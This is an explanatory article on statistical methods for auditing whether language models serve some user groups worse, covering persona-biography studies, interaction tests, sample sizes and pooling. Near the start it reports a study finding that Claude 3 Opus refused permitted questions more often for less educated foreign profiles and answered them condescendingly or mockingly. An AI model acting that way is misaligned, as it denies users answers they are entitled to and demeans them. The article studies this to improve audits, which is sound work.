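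The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin. One described Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston who plays the violin, and another described Jimmy from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'" and likes to fish and fix old cars. GPT-4 wrote many of them. For highly educated people from the United States, Iran and China, the researchers adapted descriptions that real doctoral students had posted online. They compared accuracy with each biography to accuracy without one, using a chi-square test to check whether the two sets of right and wrong answers differed by more than chance would explain.

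In the first experiment, all three models were significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA for the less educated and the non-native profiles. Another experiment tried to isolate education by using pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and other details. These were the percentages of SciQ questions that the models answered correctly:

| | No biography | US, highly educated | US, less educated | Iran, highly educated | Iran, less educated |
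|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3-8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's fall from 95.6% to 69.3% is the most striking result. Llama 3 did much worse with every one of these biographies, including those of highly educated people, and GPT-4 barely changed. On TruthfulQA, Claude fell from 78.2% to 66.2% for the less educated Iranian, while Llama 3 rose from 44.1% to 50.1%.

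Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign profiles, compared with 3.61% when given no biography. It refused less educated Americans only 3.01% of the time and highly educated foreigners 3.77%, so the increase appeared only when both traits were present. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not show this increase. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users and under 1% of its replies to highly educated ones. Claude declined questions from less educated people from Iran or Russia on subjects such as nuclear power and anatomy, but answered the same questions for others.

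### One biography is one user

The experiment shows clearly that some biographies made some models worse. It is much weaker evidence about kinds of users, because different biographies with the same labels produced very different scores. These are Llama 3's results on SciQ for American profiles in two of the experiments:

| | Isolating education | Comparing countries, male name | Comparing countries, female name |
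|---|---|---|---|
| Highly educated | 67.4% | 89.1% | 90.2% |
| Less educated | 74.3% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

Llama 3 appears to serve less educated Americans better by 7 points in the first column, but worse by about 14 in the other two. The 89.1% and 90.2% come from one text with only the name changed, so there were only two distinct highly educated American biographies, and their scores differ by about 22 points. Claude's scores also varied, from 69.3% for the less educated Iranian in one experiment to 79.8% and 80.1% for two counterparts in another.

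These differences are too large to be explained by the choice of questions. With 1,000 questions, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, even if the four runs are counted as one. More questions would narrow the margin, but the result would still describe one invented person. Similarly, if one school tries a new textbook and another keeps the old one, testing a thousand pupils in each will show precisely how the schools differ, but the teachers might be the cause.

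When a claim is about a kind of user, the unit of analysis is the profile. The auditor gives each profile one average score, then compares the scores of several profiles from each group. A chi-square test on thousands of individual answers can show only whether the particular profile text changes the model's accuracy.

How many profiles are enough depends on how much scores vary among profiles with the same label. If s is the standard deviation of those scores and each group has k separately written profiles, the 95% margin on the difference between the groups is roughly

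1.96 × s × √(2/k)

| Profiles per group | Margin if s = 2 points | Margin if s = 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±1.8 | ±8.8 |
| 30 | ±1.0 | ±5.1 |
| 100 | ±0.6 | ±2.8 |

GPT-4's SciQ scores for profiles with the same education and country never differed by more than 2.5 points, so ten profiles per group might be enough for a model like that. Llama 3 would need far more. If scores within a group had a standard deviation of 10 points, an auditor would need about 30 profiles per group to measure a gap to within 5 points, and about 60 for an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap. With only one profile per group, the auditor couldn't estimate the standard deviation or calculate a margin of error. A full calculation for clustered data would also account for the number of questions per profile.

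The profiles also need to differ in the ways that real people with the trait differ. Extra profiles add almost nothing if they differ only in name, or if they all describe, for example, fishermen who fix old cars. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), demographic signals had almost no effect on average, but the direction of the effect varied with the rest of the simulated person's profile. Of 252 estimates, 26 were significant at the 5% level, where chance would give about 13, and a joint test rejected the hypothesis that the effect was the same for all profiles. An auditor who tested only one profile could have reported an effect in either direction.

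Pairing profiles makes a study more efficient because comparing the two versions within each pair removes much of the variation between people. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, made two versions of each of 30 base profiles, one socially advantaged and one disadvantaged. On a test of emotional understanding, the average gap between versions was under 3 points for 12 of 15 models. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick scored about 5 points higher with the advantaged versions, while Qwen2.5 7B scored nearly 7 points higher with the disadvantaged ones. Adding any profile at all sometimes changed scores much more than switching between versions did. Llama 3.2 90B scored 84.9% without a profile, 64.9% with an advantaged one and 62.2% with a disadvantaged one.

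### The case for the biography design

Poole-Dayan and colleagues argue that their setup, which puts a user biography before a question, resembles ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about a user and draws on them in later conversations. They add that models can infer education and other traits from writing style, so similar effects may arise when users reveal less. They also argue that a first study needs tight control. They acknowledge that language models tend to caricature the people they describe, and say that harm to actual users was outside the scope of their work.

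They also compared the biographies based on real people with the synthetic ones and found "no systematic differences in performance", which is fair if it means that neither kind always scored higher. On Llama 3, the synthetic profile of a highly educated American did worse than the real one on SciQ and better on TruthfulQA. But a small set of profiles is unreliable because profiles differ unsystematically, so this comparison does not answer the objection about the unit of analysis.

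The argument from memory is stronger. If a stored description like that of the less educated Iranian can reduce the number of correct answers a user gets by a quarter, the developer has a fault to fix, however common such users are. One profile can show that this failure is possible, but estimating how much worse the model serves less educated people in general requires many profiles.

### Newer models and real users

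No one appears to have repeated the full experiment on the models of 2026, but related tests suggest that cues about users still matter. The invented political profiles described earlier changed how often Claude Haiku 5.5 refused survey questions, though they had little effect on GPT-6 Luna. Haq and Saldías (2026) found in *Dialect vs Demographics* that two cues to the same identity, stating it and writing in a dialect associated with it, can have opposite effects.

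The largest recent test concerns fluency. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate users' real writing requests from Chinese into English at various levels of proficiency. They scored each translation from 1 to 4 on several aspects of fluency, such as vocabulary, spelling and how well it developed its ideas. Then 34 open models answered a sample of 5,000 translated prompts, and another model graded the answers out of five. Each one-level improvement in an aspect of fluency was associated with a grade 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size.

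Using thousands of prompts avoids relying on a few biographies. However, the judge saw a good translation of the original request, so an answer could lose points for missing a detail that the weaker prompt had left out. Second-language writers also leave out details, but here the omissions came from a model. The result is good evidence that fluency affects these models' answers, but it doesn't reliably measure the size of the gap for real second-language writers.

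The best field evidence comes from the study by Wang and colleagues, in which participants used their own accounts. Answers varied much more among real users than among repeated requests with no user history. When asked for companies the user might like, GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash named Tesla 93% of the time without a history and 35% of the time in people's accounts. Personalization therefore changes what real users see, but written profiles tended to produce even more variety than real accounts, which suggests that such profiles may exaggerate its effect.

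It is still unclear whether real users in some groups get worse answers. Wang and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men but did not report a gap between them. Only two of their 13 prompts tested knowledge, and they chose those two because the models' answers already varied without any user history. They kept the survey short because people dropped out of longer ones. A better test could give each participant a different small selection of questions from a large set. With 400 users answering 13 questions each, it would collect 5,200 answers, and the analysis could still treat each person as one unit.

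## Testing whether two groups differ

Suppose users in group A prefer a new version of a model to the old one in 60% of 1,000 comparisons, and users in group B prefer it in 53% of 200. Each comparison comes from a different person. Dividing a group's distance from 50% by its standard error gives a z-score. Group A's is about 6.5, which chance would almost never produce. Group B's is about 0.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.4. An auditor might report that the update pleased group A but not group B, and conclude that the groups differ.

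That conclusion is the commonest error in subgroup analysis. Each test compared one group with 50%, and neither compared the groups with each other. The difference between them is 7 points, and because the two estimates come from different people, its standard error combines both of theirs:

√(1.55² + 3.53²) ≈ 3.9 points

The difference is therefore about 1.8 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.07 and a 95% interval from −1 to 15 points. This is the interaction test mentioned earlier. *Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) presents it as a general method for comparing two estimates using their standard errors. Readers can often apply it to a published audit that didn't include it.

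Group B's small sample contributes to the error here, but the same error can occur when both estimates are equally precise. In the blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example in which one experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, both with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is significant and the second is far from it. But the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

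Experienced researchers often make this mistake. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, checked 513 articles in five leading journals. In 157 of them the authors could have made the error, and in 79 they did. The missing test would clearly have supported the claim in about a third of those 79, but readers had no way to know whether it would have in the rest.

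The opposite mistake is to conclude that the update did nothing for group B. Group B's interval runs from 46% to 60%, so its users may like the new version almost as much as group A's do. In *Interaction effect*, Garofalo, Giovagnoli and colleagues (2022) warn against treating a non-significant result in one group as proof of no effect there.

### A difference of differences

With success rates instead of win rates, the auditor has four numbers to compare. In the earlier example, a new release raised success from 60% to 80% in group A and from 40% to 62% in group B. The interaction is the difference between the two gains, 22 − 20 = 2 points. A regression gives the same answer:

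success rate = 60 + 20 × new − 20 × B + 2 × (new × B)

"New" is 1 for users who got the new version and 0 for the others, and "B" is 1 for users in group B and 0 for those in group A. The 60 is group A's success rate with the old version, the 20 is group A's gain from the new version, and the −20 is group B's success rate minus group A's with the old version. The 2 is the interaction coefficient, which is how much more group B gained than group A.

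All four success rates contribute uncertainty to that term. With 500 users per rate, the term's standard error is about 4.2 points and its interval runs from −6 to 10. Even with 2,000 users, the auditor couldn't tell which group gained more. Interaction tests typically have low power.

Regression software often fits yes-or-no outcomes on the log-odds scale. On that scale, the interaction term in this example would be slightly negative, because group A had the larger gain in odds. An auditor who chose percentage points as the main measure should test the interaction in percentage points too.

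The result of an interaction test can depend on the scale and the significance threshold. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* (Fingerhut, Uranues and colleagues, 2024) examines a surgical trial of a patch meant to prevent leaks after part of the pancreas is removed. Among patients whose surgeons closed the wound in the organ by hand, leaks occurred in 26.2% without the patch and 10.0% with it (p = 0.014). Among those with stapled closures, the rate was 21.1% either way. The interaction test, on the log-odds scale, gave p = 0.034. In percentage points, the published counts show that the patch's effect differed by 16 points between the two groups, with an interval from −1 to 34 and a p-value of about 0.07. The researchers had looked at two subgroups and set a stricter threshold of 0.025, which the interaction did not meet. They called the effect "probably true",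 which is harder to defend than their call for a new trial to confirm it.

The calculations so far assume that each person contributes one outcome. If people rate many responses, the person has to be the unit for the standard errors, as with the written profiles discussed earlier. If the same people try both versions, ordinary error bars on a chart of the averages can mislead because they don't account for the link between a person's two outcomes, as Nieuwenhuis and colleagues explain. Plotting each group's average change with its own error bars avoids this problem.

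### Reporting the result

For the first example, an auditor could write that the new version's win rate was 7 points lower in group B than in group A, with a 95% interval from 15 points lower to 1 point higher. This sentence gives the best estimate and the range of plausible ones. "No significant difference (p = 0.07)" would omit that the gap might be large.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) recommends this style of reporting. CONSORT is a checklist of what every report of a randomized trial should contain, and many medical journals endorse it. One of its model examples is a trial in children with injured fingertips, where surgeons either replaced the fingernail or discarded it. Parents' scores for the finger's appearance favored discarding the nail, while other assessors' scores showed no difference. The interaction had a p-value of 0.044,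 just below the usual 0.05 threshold. The estimate, a ratio of odds ratios, was 0.24 with an interval from 0.06 to 0.96, where 1 would mean no difference. The disagreement between parents and assessors could therefore have been very large or close to zero.

*How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines* (2025) classifies an interaction as "sure" when p is below 0.05 and "plausible" when p is between 0.05 and 0.15, so the 7-point gap would be plausible. "Plausible" is a reasonable label, but "sure" is far too strong for a result that chance alone produces one time in twenty.

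Hopewell and colleagues also caution against reading a non-significant result as evidence that two treatments are equivalent. An auditor who wants to claim that two groups respond alike should choose the smallest gap that would matter, say 5 points, before seeing the data, and then show that the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero. The interval from −1 to 15 fails this test because its upper end is 10 points beyond that limit.

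### Age and other continuous traits

Auditors often divide age into groups, such as under 50 and over 50. Suppose the new version's win rate falls steadily from 64% among 20-year-olds to 52% among 80-year-olds. If users are spread evenly over those ages, the win rate averages 61% for the younger group and 55% for the older. This looks like a 6-point drop at 50, although people aged 49 and 51 differ by only 0.4 points. The split also hides the 6-point difference between people aged 50 and 80, who are in the same group.

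Splitting a continuous variable in two also reduces statistical power. *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer* equates the loss with discarding a third of the data.

Worse, the auditor can choose where to split users on a variable such as age. Splitting at the median, or at another point fixed in advance, does not bias the result, according to *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, but trying several points and keeping the most impressive one does. If age made no difference and an auditor tried nine cut points, one at each tenth of the sample, at least one would reach p < 0.05 about a quarter of the time. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who is disappointed by a p-value of 0.14, splits the sample at the median of the father's age, and gets 0.048.

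Grouping makes tables easier to read, but Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, point out that the statistical analysis doesn't need it. Hopewell and colleagues recommend a regression that uses the trait as measured, with a graph of how the estimated effect changes with the trait. In the example, the estimate would be a 2-point fall in win rate per decade, reported with an interval. For readers who prefer a table, the auditor can give the predicted win rates at ages 25, 50 and 75.

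The regression assumes a shape for the relationship. If the new version suits middle-aged users and annoys both teenagers and pensioners, a fitted straight line may be flat. An auditor who suspects this should plan to fit a curve from the start, since trying different shapes until one is significant is no better than hunting for a cut point.

### One trait standing in for another

Suppose that, at every age, the new version wins 62% of comparisons among frequent chatbot users and 52% among newcomers. If 80% of users under 50 are frequent users but only 30% of those over 50 are, the new version will win 60% of comparisons in the younger group and 55% in the older one. An auditor who tested only age would find a real 5-point gap and probably attribute it to age instead of how often people use chatbots.

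Randomly assigning users to versions ensures that the measured gain in each age group comes from the new version. It doesn't show that age itself explains a difference in gain between the groups, because age isn't randomly assigned and older users differ from younger ones in many other ways. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* therefore calls for further analysis when several traits show interactions, to check whether their effects are independent.

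The usual check is a regression that includes both traits. With win rates, the auditor enters age and experience together, and in this example the age effect would disappear. With success rates, each trait also needs its own interaction with the version. Without the experience interaction, the regression adjusts for frequent users' higher success rate but not for their larger gain from the new version, so it would still attribute that gain to age. Another common approach is to fit a separate regression in each age group, but *Investigating Heterogeneity of Effects and Associations Using Interaction Terms* notes that differences between such models may come from other traits that the analysis has not fully controlled for. Separate regressions also encourage readers to compare which effects were significant in which model.

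If nearly all the older users are newcomers, no regression can separate the effects of age and inexperience well, and the intervals for both will be wide. The auditor would need to recruit more older people who use chatbots often, and more young newcomers.

Even if age turns out to stand in for experience, older users still got less out of the release. The finding matters because the remedy should then target newcomers of every age.

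### Gaining less and being made worse off

Fingerhut and colleagues distinguish quantitative from qualitative interactions. In a quantitative interaction, an effect differs between groups only in size, which for a developer means that a release helped some users less than others. In a qualitative interaction, the effect differs in direction, which means that the release harmed some users. A significant interaction test can result from either. The table compares four groups with group A, whose win rate was 60%.

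| Group | Comparisons | Win rate (95% interval) | Points below group A (95% interval) | What the data support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 200 | 53% (46 to 60) | 7 (−1 to 15) | No firm conclusion |
| C | 1,000 | 54% (51 to 57) | 6 (2 to 10) | Likes the new version, but less than group A does |
| D | 200 | 46% (39 to 53) | 14 (6 to 22) | Likes it less than group A does, and may or may not prefer the old one |
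| E | 1,000 | 46% (43 to 49) | 14 (10 to 18) | Prefers the old version |

Groups D and E both trail group A by a significant 14 points, but only group E's own interval lies entirely below 50%. To show that a release made a group worse off, the group's own interval must lie entirely below 50%, however large its gap with everyone else.

Any claim based on preferences also needs support from a second measure, such as task success. If group E's success rate fell from 70% to 64%, with 1,000 users on each version, the interval for the loss would be 2 to 10 percentage points, and the developer would have good reason to keep the old version available to those users.

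Reversals are quite plausible in preference training, as in the earlier example of short and long answers. An auditor should take a possible reversal seriously and check for it in new data before reporting it.

### The record in medicine

Medical researchers have made subgroup claims for decades, and others have checked how well those claims hold up. Wallach and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims*, collected 117 claims from the abstracts of 64 randomized trials. Only 46 had support from a significant interaction test. Of those, 13 came from analyses planned in advance, and one included a correction for the number of tests. Researchers had tried to corroborate five of the 46 in later trials or pooled analyses, without success.

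Five attempts are too few to give a reliable failure rate. If every follow-up could detect a real difference, five failures in a row would happen about 3% of the time if half of such findings were real, and about 24% of the time if a quarter were. Some follow-ups may also have been too small to detect a real difference. The stronger evidence is that 71 of the 117 claims lacked support even in their own trial's data.

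The problem appears to persist. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry et al., 2024) examined 379 large cancer trials published between 2004 and 2020 and rated most claims that effects differed between subgroups as having low or very low credibility. Hopewell and colleagues cite a survey of surgical trials in which only 6% of 54 subgroup analyses used an interaction test and 91% were unplanned.

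CONSORT asks researchers to state which subgroups they examined, how they defined them and why, and which analyses they planned before seeing the data. Auditors could adopt these rules almost unchanged. An auditor who reports a gap for second-language speakers should also say whether they tested age, education and religion, and what they found for each. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the auditor planned the comparison or picked the most striking result from twenty comparisons.

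## Working out how many users are needed

A study large enough to show that a new version is better overall is usually far too small to show which users gained more from it. Gelman estimates the difference in another blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. The 16 times is relative to the sample size needed to estimate a main effect, the average effect across the whole population, which for an auditor is the overall gain.

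### Where the 16 comes from

Suppose N users take part, half from group A and half from group B, and half of each group gets the new version. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome among users in the same group with the same version. An average over n users then has a standard error of σ/√n. The overall gain is the difference between two averages of N/2 users each, so its standard error is

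√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the difference between two gains, which involves four averages of N/4 users each:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice as large. Gelman then supposes that the interaction is half the size of the overall gain, so its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of the ratio for the overall gain. Standard errors shrink with the square root of N, so making the two ratios equal takes 4², or 16, times as many users.

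The doubling assumes that the groups are equally large and that σ is about the same everywhere. The second assumption is mild, since σ stays between 40 and 50 points for any success rate from 20% to 80%. The size of the interaction is a guess about the world, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Gain in group A | Gain in group B | Overall gain | Interaction | Users needed, relative to the overall gain |
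|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 15 points | 20 points | 10 points | 16 times as many |
| 30 points | 10 points | 20 points | 20 points | 4 times as many |
| 40 points | 0 points | 20 points | 40 points | The same number |

Gelman calls the first row a reasonable starting point, because an effect worth calling "main" should be fairly stable across people. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) objects that researchers too readily assume interactions must be smaller than main effects. If a release helped one group by 20 points and hurt the other by 20, the overall gain would be zero and the interaction would be 40 points. An auditor with good reason to expect such a reversal can plan a much smaller study.

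Without such a reason, 16 is the safer default. Schweizer and Köppel themselves cite an analysis of replication projects, mostly in psychology, in which 8 of 41 interaction findings replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other findings. Low power is one likely reason so few interactions replicated. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reviewed 159 recent psychology studies and estimated that their median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%.

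### Why small studies exaggerate

Power is the probability that a study produces a significant result when a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires the true difference to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. This is because an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and it has an 80% chance of being no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true difference.

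If the overall gain is 2.8 standard errors from zero, an interaction half as large with twice the standard error is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, so the study has about a 10% chance of detecting it.

The few interaction estimates that reach significance will be badly exaggerated. Suppose a release raises success by 10 points overall, from a rate near 50%, and one group gains 5 points more than the other. A study with 785 users has 80% power to detect the overall gain, but the interaction's standard error is 7.1 points. An estimate must therefore reach about 14 points to be significant, although the true difference is 5. In Gelman's simulation, significant estimates averaged 2.4 standard errors when the true effect was 0.7 standard errors. That average would be about 17 points here. About 4% of the significant estimates would show a larger gain for the group that actually gained less.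 Reaching 80% power for the interaction would take about 12,560 users.

Low power also makes a significant result less likely to be real, as Schweizer and Köppel point out. Suppose an auditor tests 100 possible gaps, of which 20 exist. With 80% power, the tests will find about 16 of them and raise 4 false alarms. With 10% power, they will find 2 and still raise 4 false alarms.

Even careful planners can overlook the difference between the two calculations. *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)* is the protocol for a trial of hormone treatment for male infertility. It correctly calculates that detecting a rise in success from 40% to 50% takes 388 patients per arm, and it plans for 860 in total to allow for dropouts. It then states that 860 is enough to detect a 10-point difference in the treatment's effect between two kinds of patient.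 The formula above gives a power of about 30% at best for detecting that difference.

### A formula for an audit

For a level gap between two groups of n users each, with one yes-or-no outcome per user and a success rate near p, the standard error is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Setting the gap equal to 2.8 of these and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / gap²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding. For a 5-point gap in a rate near 50%, this is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 users in each group. Halving the gap quadruples the number:

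| Gap to detect | Users in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 9,810 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |

The same formula covers a gap in win rates if each user makes one comparison. Detecting a 5-point difference between two groups' gains in success takes four times as many users if each user tries only one version, because the difference involves four success rates instead of two. If everyone tries both versions and a user's outcomes with the two have a correlation of 0.5, the total number of users needed falls from 12,560 to about 3,140. The Python library *evalci* (2026) automates power calculations for comparing models.

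An auditor who already has the data can solve the formula for the smallest gap the study could reliably detect. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict patients' risks, had a median of 308 patients in its 78 subgroups. Two groups of 308 would have 80% power only for gaps of about 11 points or more in a rate near 50%. *KAISEN* estimated that detecting a 5-point difference in a measure of how equally the models identify patients at risk would require about 8,000 people per group, far more than any of its subgroups had.

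The gap in the formula should be the smallest one that would matter to users, chosen in advance. A small pilot estimates the gap too imprecisely to be used instead. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends pilots of 30 to 100 judgments for comparing two models, and gives the example of a 56% win rate in 50 comparisons. For 90% power, its formula divides 2.63 by the squared distance from 50%, which gives about 731 judgments. But the interval around that pilot result runs from 42% to 70%, and if the true win rate were 53%, the study would need about 2,900. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* advises never using an observed difference between subgroups to compute power.

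### Small groups and oversampling

Groups are rarely the same size in a random sample. If group B makes up a share s of the sample, the total number of users becomes

N = 7.85 × p(1 − p) / (s(1 − s) × gap²)

For a 5-point gap in a rate near 50%, this gives:

| Group B's share | Users in all | Users in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,140 | 1,570 |
| 20% | 4,910 | 980 |
| 10% | 8,720 | 870 |
| 2% | 40,000 | 800 |

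In the last row, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 800 users in group B, and very little from the other 39,200. The auditor can recruit far fewer users by oversampling group B, which means recruiting more of its members than its share of the population would give. A sample of 1,570 users from each group would be enough, or 3,140 in all, about a twelfth as many. If members of group B are hard to find, 1,000 of them and 3,650 others would work equally well. With fewer than about 785 users from group B, no number of other users would be enough.

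Survey organizations routinely oversample small groups. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* describes a survey with 543 Hispanic respondents out of 2,245. The previous survey, of about the same size, had 291. Finding 1,570 members of a 2% group may still mean screening about 78,500 people, but a screening question costs much less than a session of rating responses.

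An auditor who oversamples the small group can compare the two groups without weights, but the raw average no longer describes the population. Suppose the success rate is 70% in the large group and 50% in the small group, which is 2% of the population. With equal numbers from each, the raw average is 60%. To correct it, the auditor weights each user by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 for the large group and 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 for the small one. The weighted average is 69.6%, which matches the population's success rate.

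The weights make the overall average less precise. Kalton, Brick and Lê work through a similar case in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a guide to household surveys. They sample 1,000 people from each of two regions, one with 80% of the population and the other with 20%. Those 2,000 people estimate the national average only as precisely as 1,471 people chosen at random from the whole population. In the audit above, 3,140 users would give about the same precision as 1,630 chosen at random, which is still plenty for the overall average.

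Oversampling with fixed quotas also protects against a wrong guess about the group's size. If an auditor takes a random sample of 40,000 expecting 2% of users to belong to group B, but the true share is 1.5%, power falls from 80% to about 68%. In *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power*, Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013) simulated this problem in clinical trials and found that recruiting a fixed number from each group kept power at the planned level. However, researchers may have to turn people away once a quota is full, which can delay the study.

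### Many ratings from the same person

Recruiting people is expensive, so auditors often ask each user for several ratings. But ratings from one person tend to resemble each other, because some people are strict and others generous. The design effect measures how much this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of ratings per user and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same user. Dividing the total number of ratings by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent ratings. If 500 users give ten ratings each and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 5,000 ratings are as informative as about 1,350 independent ones. With 100 ratings each, the 50,000 ratings would be equivalent to only about 1,630. However many ratings these 500 users gave, the equivalent number could never exceed 500/0.3, or about 1,670.

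The correlation ρ varies widely between outcomes. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 people from the PRISM study back to rate conversations with four models, with 16 ratings per person. The correlation was 0.23 for how much they liked a conversation, 0.36 for how personalized it felt and 0.62 for how much they would pay for the model. The roughly 8,460 ratings on each scale therefore gave as much information as about 1,900 independent ratings for liking, but only about 820 for willingness to pay. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), where 100 people each rated the quality of about 17 short case descriptions, the correlation was only about 0.08.

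Comparisons can reduce the problem, because a strict user is strict about both responses. When PRISM-X participants chose the best of four opening responses, the correlation between the same person's decisions to pick or not pick a particular model was about 0.06. It would be higher if different people consistently preferred different models, which is the kind of difference an audit looks for.

Ignoring the design effect can make a study look much more precise than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same problem in tests that ask many questions about each passage. On one of these tests, the correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

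### More runs, more prompts or more users

If software can score the responses, an auditor can also run the model several times on the same prompt. Whether that helps depends on where the variation comes from. Suppose 30% of the variation in scores comes from differences between users, 40% from differences between one user's prompts, and 30% from randomness in the model's answers. With 500 users, each supplying their own prompts, the options compare as follows:

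| Prompts per user | Runs per prompt | Equivalent independent scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 710 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,350 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 1,470 |
| Unlimited | Any number | 1,670 |

Adding prompts helps much more here than rerunning the same ones, because each new prompt also adds a run. Repeated runs are most useful when the model's answers vary a lot and new prompts are scarce, for example when an auditor wants to know how the model treats a few important requests. But the gain can be small. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. About 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Models set to answer more randomly might benefit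 more.

Giving both groups the same prompts removes most of the effect of prompt difficulty on the gap between them. The auditor still needs a wide range of prompts, since a gap on ten questions about tax may not appear on other topics.

Only adding users can raise the limit in the last row of the table, because differences between the people in a group don't average out when the same people answer more questions. Repeated runs can't replace users in a panel, just as they couldn't replace written profiles in the biography experiment.

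### Showing that no group is underserved

Suppose an audit includes 50 second-language speakers and 5,000 other users, and the model succeeds for 60% of the first group and 70% of the second. The gap has a p-value of 0.15, and its 95% confidence interval runs from second-language speakers doing 4 points better to doing 24 points worse. A developer might report that the audit found no significant difference, but a study of this size would miss a true 10-point gap about 70% of the time.

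A developer who hopes for a non-significant result has a reason to recruit fewer people. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that interaction tests can give "a false sense of consistency" because trials rarely have enough patients for them.

Like the earlier claim that two groups respond alike, a claim that no group is underserved needs an interval that excludes any gap larger than a limit fixed in advance, called the equivalence margin. A margin of 5 percentage points means tolerating a model that fails up to 50 more people per thousand in one group than in another. That may be reasonable for recipe suggestions but far too lax for medical advice. Publishing the interval lets readers apply a stricter margin.

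If the only concern is that group B might do worse, just the lower end of the interval matters. When the two groups truly fare equally well, about 1,570 users in each give an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point shortfall. Ruling out a 5-point gap in either direction takes about 2,100 in each. If group B actually trails by 2 points, ruling out a 5-point shortfall takes about 4,360 in each group, because the true gap is only 3 points from the margin.

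A claim that no group is underserved requires every group to pass. If an audit covers ten groups and each has an independent 80% chance of passing, all ten will pass only about 11% of the time, even if the model serves everyone equally well. The auditor should therefore plan for higher power in each group. Even then, the claim covers only the groups in the audit.

Checking only whether the estimated gap is below the margin is much less reliable than also checking that its interval excludes the margin. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness audits of the same models under different numerical settings, such as less precise arithmetic, and judged each gap against a limit of 0.05. Of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the limit, 6 changed between pass and fail under at least one setting, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it changed.

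If the interval includes both zero and gaps beyond the margin, the question is unresolved. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends labelling groups too small to test as "unresolved" and reporting the raw gap, the interval and the smallest gap the study could have detected. In its simulations, a planted gap of 0.15 was significant in about 9% of runs with 5 people in the group and about 95% of runs with 120. For a group that will always be small, an auditor can borrow information from similar groups or look for direct evidence of how the model treats its members, such as refusals that begin when a user mentions their country.

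## Estimating results for small groups by pooling information

Auditors usually estimate each group's result from that group's data alone, but groups defined by several attributes often have little data. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Auditors often drop groups that small or merge them into "other", and either choice can hide a model's failures on those groups.

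Partial pooling keeps small groups in the analysis. It estimates each group's result from its own data and everyone else's. The smaller the group, the more weight the other groups' data gets.

### A weighted average

The simplest version assumes that the groups' true results follow a bell curve around the overall mean, and that sampling error follows a bell curve too. Statisticians call this the normal-normal model. A group's estimate is then

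estimate = w × group's own mean + (1 − w) × overall mean

w = τ² / (τ² + se²)

Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the groups' true results, and se is the standard error of the group's own mean.

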